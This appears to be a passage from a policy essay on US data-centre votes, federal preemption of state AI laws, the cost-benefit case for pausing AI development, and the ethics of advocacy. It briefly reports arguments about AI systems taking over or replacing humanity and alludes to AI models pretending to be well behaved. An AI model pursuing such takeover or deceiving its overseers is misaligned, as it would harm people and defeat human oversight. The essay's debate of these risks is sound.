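A habit of approving or rejecting whatever is on the ballot probably does not explain the pattern, because opponents of data centres won whether they had to vote yes or no. In most of Ohio they had to vote yes to a ban, and in parts of Illinois, New Jersey and Nevada they had to vote no to a proposal that favoured data centres.

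However, the places that voted were not typical of the country, because communities are more likely to hold a vote if a developer has plans there or opponents have already organised. A town that wanted a data centre would have had little reason to put one to a vote. Conserve Ohio, a group that opposes the largest data centres, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed.

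Data centres bring investment, construction jobs and property taxes, and their supporters told voters so. Most of these communities still rejected data centres, but the economic argument may have had some effect. If Build American AI's advertising reduced support for a ban in an Ohio town from 75 to 70 percent, the ban would still pass easily and the ads would appear to have failed completely. The ads ran on at least 16 stations, so researchers might learn about their effect by comparing similar towns inside and outside the areas those stations reach.

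Opponents mostly disputed who gains and who loses from data centres, rather than whether anyone would make money from them. Voters told reporters that they worried about water, noise, land and electricity supply. An organiser in El Paso complained to Ruddock that the people closing rural schools were "also giving billions to data centers", a reference to Texas's tax exemption, which one research group expects to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, linked data centres to the high cost of living.

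Build American AI had held up Texas and Georgia, along with Colorado, as models for other states. In November, voters in Texas and Georgia elected governors who had called for a pause in building data centres. The national swing to Democrats helped both candidates, and Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide campaign. But the results at least show that candidates could oppose the construction boom and win in states where the industry had thought the politics favourable.

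Like the polls on data centres, these votes are weak evidence of support for AI safety rules or for a pause in AI development. Few of the residents' reported worries were about how capable AI models become, although AI companies may have to train new models more slowly if enough towns refuse data centres.

### Growth, China and the attempt to override state laws

Supporters of a national rulebook made the economic argument to both Congress and voters that different state rules would hold back American companies and help China. Sacks's statement about red tape is one version of this argument. Build American AI's online ads urged people to support a national standard instead of "state-by-state AI rules", though Transformer found that neither the group nor its affiliates had said in any detail what the standard should contain.

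Attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025, although Republicans controlled both houses and the president agreed with this argument. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a large budget bill. Later in the year, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to must-pass legislation.

The lopsided vote is weaker evidence of senators' opinions than it seems. Ted Cruz, the freeze's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. Senators could also accept that a patchwork of state laws slows growth and still vote against the freeze, because Congress had no national safety rules to replace those laws. Public First Action takes roughly that position. It opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026), which leaves room for a national law with stronger protections.

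In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, which Toscano and Stone describe as a response to the failures in Congress. The order directed Sacks and the head of the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state's laws, so Congress still had to act. The White House published a framework in March 2026, but the country still had no comprehensive AI law, according to *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*. In August, Trump was still pushing to override "cumbersome" state rules, according to Jenkins (2026) in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

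The argument about growth and China hardly changed between the summer and winter of 2025. It did not win a majority in Congress, where members answer to governors, parents' groups and state legislators of their own party. But the president already believed it and could sign an order without Congress's agreement, so the order does not show that the argument had become more persuasive.

The White House also pressed individual states. Early in 2026 it urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill that would have required AI companies to be more open. Axios reports that Fiefia made AI money and "tech oligarchs" a theme of his campaign for the state senate and won in June. One local race is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Toscano and Stone's finding about strongly Republican states such as Utah.

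## Whether supporters of a pause should concede large benefits

Unlike most voters in 2026, campaigners for a pause in AI development have to weigh it against the growth and medical progress it would delay, and many start by granting that AI has a lot to offer. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that lobbies governments for a pause, says in its *FAQ* that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists. Its proposal would leave almost all existing AI legal and would stop only the development of more powerful general-purpose systems, until people know how to make them provably safe and have them under democratic control.

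Whether this position is sound and whether it wins people over are separate questions, and arithmetic helps only with the first.

### One exception, or most of the economy

Matthew Barnett, a writer who wants AI development to go faster, thinks it will become less credible over time to favour technology but make an exception for AI. Simple growth models imply that AI able to replace human workers would raise economic growth rates tenfold or more. AI would then be behind most innovation and most improvement in living standards, so an exception for AI would be an exception for nearly everything. Barnett compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880, since much of the progress that followed depended on that one technology.

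His first premise can hold even if AI doesn't bring explosive growth. If the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and by the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas expect with it, AI would supply at least half of all growth. Under Acemoglu's latest estimate, a gain of 0.55 percent in total over a decade, AI would supply less than 3 percent of growth. Anyone who concedes large benefits therefore more or less concedes this premise too.

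The premise that a pause would stop this growth is weaker, because companies could keep finding uses for the systems they already have. One reader told Barnett that if AI's basic abilities stopped improving in 2027, growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year as engineers adapted AI to robotics and other work. Barnett was very sceptical, pointing out that most pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which would also make training robots more expensive. The growth lost to a pause therefore depends on its design. Limiting only the largest training runs would reduce growth less than limiting chips.

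Electricity is also a weaker analogy for a pause than Barnett suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that factories took decades to gain much from electric power. If new generator designs had been frozen partway through those decades, most of the gains from existing generators would still have come afterward. A freeze in 1880 would have sacrificed far more, because there was little worth installing yet. If firms adapt to AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a pause now would be more like the later freeze.

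Barnett's last premise is that AI's risks are not unique. He argues that farming threatened the whole world hunter-gatherers knew, and did wipe out entire cultures, yet most people today are glad it happened. One reply was that the first farmers expected their own children to benefit, and would probably have refused to farm if they had foreseen invasion and replacement. Most hunter-gatherers never made the choice, since farming peoples outnumbered and displaced them. Barnett accepted that earlier generations understood less about the trade they were making, but still thought it was a good one.

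The risk of human extinction also differs in kind from a loss of income, because extinction is permanent, whereas a country that gives up a year of growth can still grow the next year. Supporters of a pause single AI out because of this risk, and AI's share of economic growth doesn't affect whether the risk is real. If Barnett is right about growth, making an exception for AI is expensive but still consistent.

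### How much risk a pause must remove

A pause is worth its cost if

risk removed × loss in a catastrophe > value of the gains delayed

The break-even reduction in risk is therefore the value of the delayed gains divided by the loss. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Clancy calculates the gains if American incomes grew by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent in a single year. Each person would be $90 a year richer for another 25 working years, which comes to $765 billion for 340 million Americans. If medicine advanced in proportion, each would also live 1.8 days longer. At $282,000 per year of life, the lowest value the US health department uses, the extra days add $479 billion, for a total of about $1.2 trillion.

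Suppose a one-year pause costs one percentage point of growth, after which the economy grows at the rate it would have without the pause but stays a year behind. The cost is ten times Clancy's figure, or $12.4 trillion. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, who would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average. If each year of life is worth $282,000, the loss is about $3,800 trillion. The pause breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.32 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 300. If it lowers the chance by one percentage point, its benefit is three times its cost.

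If supporters of a pause concede more growth, the reduction in risk needed to break even rises in proportion. If AI would have brought growth of 12 percent, which is within the range Amodei has mentioned, and the pause lowers growth by ten percentage points instead of one, it has to reduce risk by 3.2 percentage points. This figure is somewhat too high, because an extra dollar matters less to people who are already much richer.

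Estimates of AI's danger vary at least as much as estimates of its effect on growth, which differ by a factor of ten or more. PauseAI cites AI safety researchers whose estimates of the risk range from 2 to 97 percent. Nobody has measured how much of that risk a year's pause would remove.

### If AI could give people another thousand years

Clancy calculates that a little more progress would add a day or two to people's lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) calculates that people could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40 if superintelligence lowered everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old. PauseAI asks whether anyone would board a plane that its engineers gave a 14 percent chance of crashing. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation, because the patient is also in danger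 if he refuses, just as about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

Bostrom counts only people now alive. He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives people a longer life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

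Most proposals for a pause are proposals to wait, so Bostrom's second model is more relevant to them. Each year of waiting lets researchers make AI safer, but people die in the meantime who might have lived to see the cures. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the yearly rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6 percent. People who face a 20 percent risk should then wait about eight months. The table shows Bostrom's results for several starting risks.

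| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

With a starting risk of 20 percent, a one-year pause breaks even in this model if it removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But the model overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which produces the right average life expectancy but too many early deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of the eight billion now alive. With that death rate, the break-even reduction falls to little more than half a point, and the best delay in the 20 percent case rises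 from eight months to 11 years. Eleven years is an overestimate, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, but the best delay is still several years.

Barnett also defends faster AI mainly by its benefits to people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (January 2026), he says that a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay for one point would not. He estimates that a ten-year delay would mean nearly a billion deaths, although at 170,000 a day the total would be about 620 million. At that rate, and with a starting risk of 20 percent, a ten-year delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by roughly 6 points. By this calculation, too, the one-year delay is worthwhile and the ten-year delay is not, so a supporter of a pause could agree with Barnett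 about both.

They disagree about how much risk a delay would remove. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that a delay would hardly reduce it, because people made planes, lifts and anaesthesia safe by using them widely and fixing what went wrong. One reader objected that people adapt to a technology more easily when it changes slowly, which is a reason not to speed AI up. Barnett also wrote, before the AI incidents of summer 2026, that he saw no evidence that AI models only pretend to be well behaved.

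### When to pause

Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours a short pause late in development. He expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have a finished system to study, so he would move quickly until one exists and then wait months or a few years before putting it to general use.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result in a scenario where computing power keeps growing during a pause. A company that stops for a year can then catch up quickly, but its existing model remains dangerous during the pause. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to total risk exposure during the pause and subtracts 0.201 afterwards. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the model that people live with in the meantime is more dangerous. The benefit of an early pause assumes that the risk of each step forward rises only in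 proportion to its speed. If the risk grows faster than that, rushing to catch up could cancel the benefit.

Bostrom lists such a rush among many ways a pause could backfire. A temporary pause could also become permanent, or push development into military programmes and less cooperative countries. A pause that raises the risk isn't worth having even if AI has no economic benefits.

### Objections to Bostrom

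Most critics attacked Bostrom's choice of what to count. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom replaces people's actual wishes with a calculation of their well-being. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks AI companies need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Nothing suggests that companies have this consent. Most American voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute said companies should first show they can control such AI.

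In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. A third pointed out that if 97 percent of people were certain to die so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, Bostrom's first model would rate this the same as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Most people would be appalled by the first option, though it is arguably better than the second because the survivors could have descendants.

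Bostrom answered that his first model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He regards counting only living people as one element to combine with others, not as a complete moral view. He writes in the paper that the analysis implies no particular policy, which Haggstrom calls a deniability clause. Haggstrom has a point, because Bostrom also writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and a busy official is more likely to remember that analogy than the qualifications elsewhere.

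### Counting future generations

Counting future generations changes the calculation. In an earlier essay, Bostrom estimated that more than 10²³ people could eventually live if humanity spread through space. Even if delaying AI by a year were as bad as the deaths of all eight billion people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 12 trillion. On this calculation, AI's benefits to the present generation hardly matter, so a supporter of a pause can concede them without weakening the case for one.

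Waiting is still risky on this view, because something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose war, pandemics and other dangers carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would eliminate that risk. If the risk from AI is 20 percent, a one-year pause must lower it by 0.08 percentage points to break even. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily such reasoning made a risk of a few percent look like a rational gamble for humanity. He found that people who care only about their own survival should accept even larger risks.

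Even a little concern for later generations can greatly lengthen the delay in Bostrom's model. One reader reran it for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future people. In the 20 percent case, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and these people could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

Barnett rejects this way of counting for two main reasons. First, nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, when experts cannot agree on what a housing law will do in twenty. Second, AI systems that killed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be terrible for the eight billion people who died but would not end intelligent life. He argues that anyone who justifies a delay by its effects on the far future must show that it would change that future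 permanently and predictably, not merely postpone a handover to AI.

His second reason works only if a future run by AI would be about as good as one run by people. David Denkenberger replied that the two are extremely unlikely to be equally valuable, so the choice between them has enormous consequences whichever is better. Barnett answered that humans will probably lose control eventually, in which case preventing a takeover now would extend human control only briefly. Denkenberger agreed that this is likely but said Barnett's argument requires it to be practically certain. If humans have even a 1 percent chance of keeping control for good, the stakes are still astronomical. Toby Tremlett added that an engineered pandemic could kill everyone before AI can run its own power stations, leaving no successor.

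In a June 2026 exchange with Barnett, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, made the simpler objection that AI's benefits should not be counted over millions of years if its harms are not. Barnett's January essay largely avoids this problem because it rests on medicine and prosperity for people alive today. The objection applies more to his electricity argument, where he looks forward to a future in which most friendships, discoveries and joys belong to digital people, and gives this as a reason not to treat human extinction as the end of everything. Anyone who leaves out AI's far-future harms because they are too uncertain should leave out its far-future benefits for the same reason.

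Someone who accepts Wiblin's objection can still choose either timescale. On the short one, a one-year pause has to cut risk by between a third of a point and about 3 points in these examples. On the long one, a cut of less than a tenth of a point is enough. A supporter can therefore argue for a pause without relying on 10²³ future lives, but the pause then has to reduce risk by more.

### Conceding, disputing or leaving the benefits aside

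Supporters of a pause are more consistent if they concede that AI could bring large benefits. Nearly every account of an AI takeover assumes extraordinarily capable AI, and Barnett points out that such AI could also cure diseases. But the concession should be conditional. One reader objected to Barnett's claim that such power could "just as easily" do good, because curing ageing is a specific goal, while AI could harm humanity as a side effect of pursuing almost any sufficiently ambitious goal. Supporters can therefore say that the benefits will be large if people stay in control of AI, and that a pause makes it more likely that they will.

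Conceding large benefits makes a permanent ban much harder to defend. If Bostrom's figures are right, people who care only about those now alive should accept almost any risk rather than never build superintelligence. A supporter who accepts these figures has to either propose a temporary pause with a clear condition for ending it or explain why future generations or people's own wishes should count. Sanders and Casar, who want a permanent ban, would need the second argument.

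Some campaigners, including the Future of Life Institute, concede only the benefits of AI tools, not those of superintelligence. Barnett replies that specialised medical AI would achieve much less than general systems that can do many human jobs. He says more money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners also depended on other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. If he is right, people who want only AI tools must accept slower medical progress, and they should acknowledge this.

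Whether conceding benefits persuades anyone is less clear, and no experiment has tested a warning that begins with a concession. In Efendic and colleagues' experiment, people who read that a technology had large benefits came to think it less risky, so conceding large benefits first could weaken the warning. But most people in the Annenberg survey expected AI to help medical research, and they may distrust a speaker who denies it.

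Disputing the benefits of AI makes a pause appear to sacrifice less growth. If a one-year pause reduces growth by only a tenth of a point, the break-even reduction in risk falls to 0.03 points. This argument is sound if the gains will be small because firms adapt slowly or buyers are scarce, but it defeats itself if the reason is that AI is weak, since weak AI is also less dangerous, as the earlier model of support for regulation showed. A campaign that relies on low growth forecasts could also lose its case after two or three years of rapid growth. It may not gain much in the meantime, because most people in Blue Rose's survey already distrusted the promise of shared gains.

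In *Pausing AI is progress*, Elmore and De Simone, who organise PauseAI's American branch, dispute AI's benefits but not its power. They argue that even a superintelligence that shares human aims could leave people alive and content but "a domesticated species" that no longer makes its own decisions. They want to consider conditions for resuming development, such as trustworthy institutions, plans for mass unemployment and broad consent, perhaps through a global referendum. These conditions might take decades to meet, so people who value longer lives and higher incomes would lose far more from this pause than from a one-year delay.

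The remaining option is not to mention the benefits. This doesn't weaken an argument based on future generations, because AI's benefits to people now alive barely affect the total being weighed. It may also work well with a general audience, since participants in Engagious' dial tests disbelieved much of the optimistic script. But opponents will bring up the cost, as ITIF did in response to Sanders and Casar's bill, and warnings about cost lowered support for regulation in Kuo and Gallego's experiment. Silence is riskier for a campaign that wants a pause than for one that wants safety tests, which cost much less. It is also riskier in a committee hearing than on a leaflet, because a legislator can ask how many people would die waiting for a cure.

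## What advocates may legitimately argue

Leaving AI's benefits off a leaflet may help a campaign to pause AI development and still be dishonest. Experiments and message tests can show which arguments persuade people, but not which ones advocates are entitled to use. That depends on whether advocates may use arguments they don't believe or that aren't their real reasons, and on whether they may, or even must, leave out a truth because it would weaken support for a policy they think is good.

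### Lies, selective truths and borrowed premises

An advocate lies if she says something she believes is false and means her audience to believe it. If she expects AI to eliminate few jobs but tells a union meeting that it will eliminate most jobs, she is lying, even if mass unemployment follows. An advocate who repeats a bad forecast she believes may be careless, but she is not lying.

Baiasu and Loriaux, in *Sincerity in Politics and International Relations*, distinguish sincerity from candour. A sincere person means what she says, but she can keep secrets and need not say everything she thinks. She must not try to make others believe what she does not believe herself. This rules out lying, as well as exaggerating or concealing things to control what other people think and do.

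An advocate can mislead by selection even if every sentence she writes is true. An advocate for a pause could quote the AI Policy Institute's finding that 82 percent want proof of control before companies build superhuman AI, but omit that only 21 percent preferred a ban to safety standards. Many readers would then conclude that a pause is most voters' first choice. A company does the same if it quotes Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 7 percent gain to an audience that will take it for the general view of economists. Every leaflet leaves things out, so omission is not wrong in itself, but it is wrong when the writer expects readers to draw a conclusion that she knows the missing facts would undermine.

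Stressing a true but secondary reason is different, because any false impression it leaves is about the speaker, not AI. A legislator may believe that AI threatens both jobs and human survival, and talk mostly about jobs even though she cares mostly about survival. Her listeners learn something true about AI, but they may misjudge what she wants and when she will be satisfied.

An advocate can also argue from premises she does not share. A secular campaigner might tell Catholics that they have a reason to support safety testing because the Pope has called for moral discernment among AI builders. She isn't lying about the Pope's authority if she makes clear that she is talking about their beliefs, not her own.

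### Reasons that other citizens could accept

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the philosopher John Rawls (1997) argued that because free people will always disagree about religion and the meaning of life, those who exercise political power owe others a "duty of civility". They must explain their positions on fundamental questions using political values that other free and equal citizens might reasonably accept, and they must sincerely believe that the reasons they would give for a decision are sufficient to justify it. The duty is moral, not legal, because enforcing it by law would violate free speech.

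Rawls applied this standard to judges, officials, candidates and their campaign managers. He thought ordinary citizens should hold officials to it, but it does not govern the media, churches, universities or private associations. PauseAI and an industry lobby are therefore largely exempt, although a senator who repeats their arguments is not. Super PACs are harder to classify because they are supposed to work independently of candidates. Rawls also limited the duty to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, so it probably does not cover a rule on incident reporting but might cover a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

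A fear of extinction easily passes this test. Almost everyone has reason to want to stay alive, whatever their religion, and the dispute about how likely AI is to kill them is about evidence. The argument that a pause justifies almost any sacrifice because 10²³ people might live in the future is less suitable, because it relies on a contested moral view about how much possible people count. A legislator who finds that argument the most convincing could still defend a pause by its value to people alive today. But she would have to believe that this value is enough to justify the pause by itself, and the break-even figures for a pause are much higher when future generations aren't counted.

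Many philosophers find the duty of civility too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, some would let citizens, and perhaps even elected officials, debate without being bound by it. One group of critics holds that a law can be legitimate if every citizen has a good reason to accept it, even if no two have the same reason. On this view, called convergence, a union member who fears layoffs and a researcher who fears extinction could each be justified in supporting a pause in AI development without adopting the other's argument.

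Rawls allowed people to argue from beliefs they do not hold, which he called reasoning from conjecture. The speaker guesses at the listener's basic beliefs and tries to show that they support a conclusion the listener has rejected. Rawls required the speaker to be open about doing this and to say that she does not assert the premises herself.

The philosopher Jonathan Quong doubts that such arguments can be sincere. Enrico Zoffoli's chapter in Baiasu and Loriaux's book illustrates the objection with two imaginary citizens, Andy and Bea. Andy thinks Bea's religion is false, so he seems unable to say honestly that it gives her a good reason to support a law. Robert Audi raised the same worry when he asked, "Why should others be moved if I am not?"

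Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, answers that one person can reasonably hold a belief that another thinks is false. Deborah does not accept the authority of the Torah, but she can see that Charles, who does, has a reason not to eat pork. Similarly, Aristotle had good grounds for thinking that the sun went round the earth, given what he knew. Zoffoli objects that many people do not view their neighbours' beliefs so generously. An atheist who quotes the Pope cannot use Billingham's defence if he regards all religion as irrational.

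Billingham does not extend this permission to factual mistakes. If Alf knows that Betty supports a law only because of false information, and he relies on her error, he manipulates her. So a campaigner may appeal to a town's religious duty to care for the land. But if she knows from the engineers' report that a data centre won't drain the reservoir, she may not exploit residents' belief that it will.

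Micah Schwartzman of the University of Virginia also defends reasoning from conjecture against the charge of insincerity. He addresses two further objections, that the practice is a form of cultural imperialism and that the speaker may lack the authority to interpret someone else's beliefs. A software engineer who tells Catholics what their faith implies about AI would likely face both objections.

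### When listeners cannot check

Schwartzman (2008) argued that, barring exceptional circumstances, judges should not say things they think are false or seriously misleading. He later extended the case for sincerity to citizens and officials. In 2011, he argued that public deliberation becomes much less effective at finding the truth if everyone expects others to offer insincere reasons for strategic ends.

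One objection is that an argument is equally good whoever makes it. A lobbyist paid to oppose an AI law might notice a flaw that its supporters missed, and excluding his argument because he doesn't believe it would leave everyone less informed. The objection is right about arguments that listeners can check. For example, anyone can redo the multiplication behind Acemoglu's growth estimate without knowing what he thinks.

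Much of the AI debate depends on testimony. When an engineer says that her company's newest model frightens her, most voters cannot inspect the model, so her fear is their evidence. If she is pretending, they wrongly believe they have learned something about the model. Sincerity therefore matters most when the public is least able to check a claim, as with many claims about what unreleased systems can do.

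*Motive Matters* gives an example in which motive seems important even though the argument is respectable. Someone opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people. Reasonable people can oppose it for other reasons, but he would not be reasoning in good faith if he used their reasons. A senator who opposes AI testing to please a donor, and talks only about innovation, is in a similar position. But his opponents still have to answer the point about innovation, because other people sincerely believe it and because opponents can rarely prove his motive.

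Sincere people can also argue badly. An advocate who never checks the alarming stories she hears about AI may sincerely believe all of them, but her audience can't rely on her. *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate* argues that reformers should look beyond sincerity to the principles of debate that would improve democratic decisions.

### Doing it for a client

Lobbyists, lawyers and campaign consultants often defend questionable tactics by pointing to their job. Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, examines this defence using the case of a campaign strategist who distorts an opponent's record and deceives voters. He pairs each excuse that might be true with a stronger claim that people easily confuse with it.

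| What might be true | What the strategist would need to show |
|---|---|
| Voters expect deception | Voters consent to deception |
| The rules of politics allow it | Fairness to the other players allows it |
| It does more good than harm in total | It benefits some people and leaves nobody worse off |
| Someone else would do it anyway | Someone else would do it more viciously |
| The job requires it | Morality requires people to do the job as defined |
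| A professional should set aside self-interest | A professional should set aside moral judgement |

Applbaum argues that the claims on the left justify little even when they are true, and that those on the right would justify a lot but are false. No claim on the right follows from the one paired with it on the left.

Applbaum illustrates the problem with two imaginary countries. In Badland, people cheat, poison and manipulate one another for their own gain. In Roland, people have the same conflicts and inflict the same harms, but each acts as a trustee for somebody else, so they take pride in their professional virtue. It is hard to see why hiring an agent should turn a wrong into a duty. He says a promise to wrong a third person has no moral force, whether a contract killer or a "contract liar" makes it.

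Defenders of partisan advocacy usually reply that competition among partisans produces good results overall. A courtroom may reach better verdicts if each lawyer argues only one side, and a democracy may choose better policies if companies and safety campaigners each make the strongest case they can. Applbaum wants them to explain how misleading advertising leads to legitimate government. The comparison with a court is weak because a jury hears both lawyers under rules of evidence that a judge enforces, while a voter may see ten advertisements from one side and none from the other.

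Applbaum argues that even if the competition works, the system's success doesn't settle what people may do within it: "Invisible hands don't violate people—people violate people." It may be healthy for a society to contain conflicting beliefs about AI, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to spread a belief they think is false.

He admits that consequentialists, who judge actions and institutions only by their results, would disagree. If they are right, there is no deep objection to an adversarial profession whose benefits at least match its harms. He thinks that a person who deceives others owes each of them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a large total benefit seldom provides one.

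Advocates also worry that honesty puts them at a disadvantage against less honest opponents. This would be a stronger excuse if they had evidence that accurate messages fail, but Blue Rose's test of its inflated job-loss figure did not provide any.

### Effective and honest

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, described the advocate's temptation in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that scientists had to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a double ethical bind that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, which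 he hoped meant being both.

Schneider's opponents quoted the middle of this passage for years and usually left out the end. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon wrote in *APS News* that Schneider had said scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor of the error after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites and that he rejected the idea that the ends justify the means.

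Schneider was right about the misquotation, but his original remark spoke of a balance between honesty and effectiveness, which suggests that a speaker may give up a little of one for more of the other. A speaker who hopes to be both honest and effective still needs to know what to do when she can't be both.

His practical advice is better. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writings ranging from short articles to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the caveats. He also wanted scientists to separate what can happen and how likely it is from what to do about it, which is a choice about values. When they give a probability, they should say whether it comes from data or judgement.

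PauseAI's question about boarding a plane with a 14 percent chance of crashing follows the first piece of advice, since it is alarming and includes the odds. It follows the last less well, because engineers can estimate a plane's chance of crashing from the records of many flights, while the figure for AI comes from experts' opinions about something that has never happened. A campaign could fix this by adding a sentence that explains the difference. The slogan has to be fair on its own, because most people who see it will not read the longer writings.

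### Keeping quiet for the good of the policy

People who worry about AI have long had reason to think that true statements can do harm. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field worked in private for years, partly because its members feared that public attention might start a race to build superintelligence. The fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience and was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI.

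A numerical example illustrates the consequentialist case for silence. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and an economist's truthful remark that AI's benefits are small would lower the chance of a pause by 1 in 1,000. With eight billion people alive, her silence would save 80,000 lives on average. A slightly less informed public seems a small harm by comparison, so a strict consequentialist would say she must keep quiet.

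The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that, on utilitarian grounds, it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that utilitarians should keep this doctrine itself fairly quiet. Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House" utilitarianism, comparing its followers to colonial administrators who hid their governing principles from the people they ruled. He objected that it divides society into an elite that knows the real reasons for a policy and a public that the elite manages. He also doubted that anyone could keep the two ways of thinking separate in their own mind.

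Williams's objection applies closely to AI. An advocate who hides evidence so that voters will support a pause has decided for them how to trade growth, medicine and safety against one another. Her motive may be excellent, but the voters would live with the drawbacks of the pause as well as the benefits.

Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it would fail once its principle became public. Biologists can announce that they will not publish recipes for dangerous viruses, and the rule still works. Most people would thank them. But if economists announced that they would hide any growth estimate that weakens the case for a pause, nobody would trust the estimates they did publish.

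The test permits a good deal of secrecy. Negotiators can conceal how far they will compromise, and inspectors can arrive without warning, because the public can approve those practices in advance. The test also permits ordinary silence. Kant held that a man who cannot avoid answering may not lie, even to a murderer who asks where his friend is hiding. Most people think he was wrong, but an exception for murderers does not extend to a voter asking about AI, who is not planning a crime and has a right to make the decision.

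Consequentialists can answer all this without giving up their theory by counting the trust lost when concealment is discovered. According to Transformer, years of private meetings gave AI safety a reputation for opacity. The researcher Richard Ngo said that outsiders find it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations", particularly when those motivations lead to the same behaviour as seeking power would.

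Such a remark also has an unknown effect on opinion and could raise support for a pause instead of lowering it. Suppose the economist thinks there is a 60 percent chance that speaking would lower the chance of a pause by 1 in 1,000, and a 40 percent chance that it would raise it by as much. The average gain from silence then falls from 80,000 lives to 16,000. Suppose also that, if she stays silent, there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone exposes her, and that the scandal would lower the chance of a pause by 3 in 1,000. The average loss from that risk is 24,000 lives, which is more than the gain from silence, so she should speak.

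If she had started with 70 percent instead of 60, the gain from silence would have been 32,000 lives and she should have kept quiet. A ten-point difference in a guess changes the answer, and she has almost no evidence for the guess. Someone who already wants a pause can easily choose the number that suits her. Uncertainty about the effect on opinion is therefore a poor reason for concealment, even for a person who thinks only consequences matter. Justifying concealment would take strong evidence of serious harm, as with instructions for making a pathogen.

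The same uncertainty means that speaking might not help the policy either. But officials still need accurate growth estimates to plan budgets and retraining, whatever they think of a pause.

### An economist who expects small gains

Suppose an economist estimates that AI will add 1 percent to output in ten years and supports a pause because she fears that a later system could escape control. She can leave her growth estimate out of an article about safety testing, since people don't read such an article to learn about productivity. But if a committee has invited her to give that estimate at a hearing on what a pause would cost, leaving it out would mislead the committee.

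If an advocate says she expects only small economic gains from AI, a senator may ask whether an AI that adds so little can be dangerous. She then has to say why she expects small gains, even if her reason is that current systems are unreliable. That reason weakens her case unless she can explain why later systems will be different.

An advocate of a pause may be tempted to quote a rival's forecast of huge economic growth, even if she doubts it, because it makes AI sound powerful and a pause urgent. She cannot honestly present the forecast as her own view, but she can say that she doubts it and that anyone who believes it should take the risks of such a powerful technology seriously.

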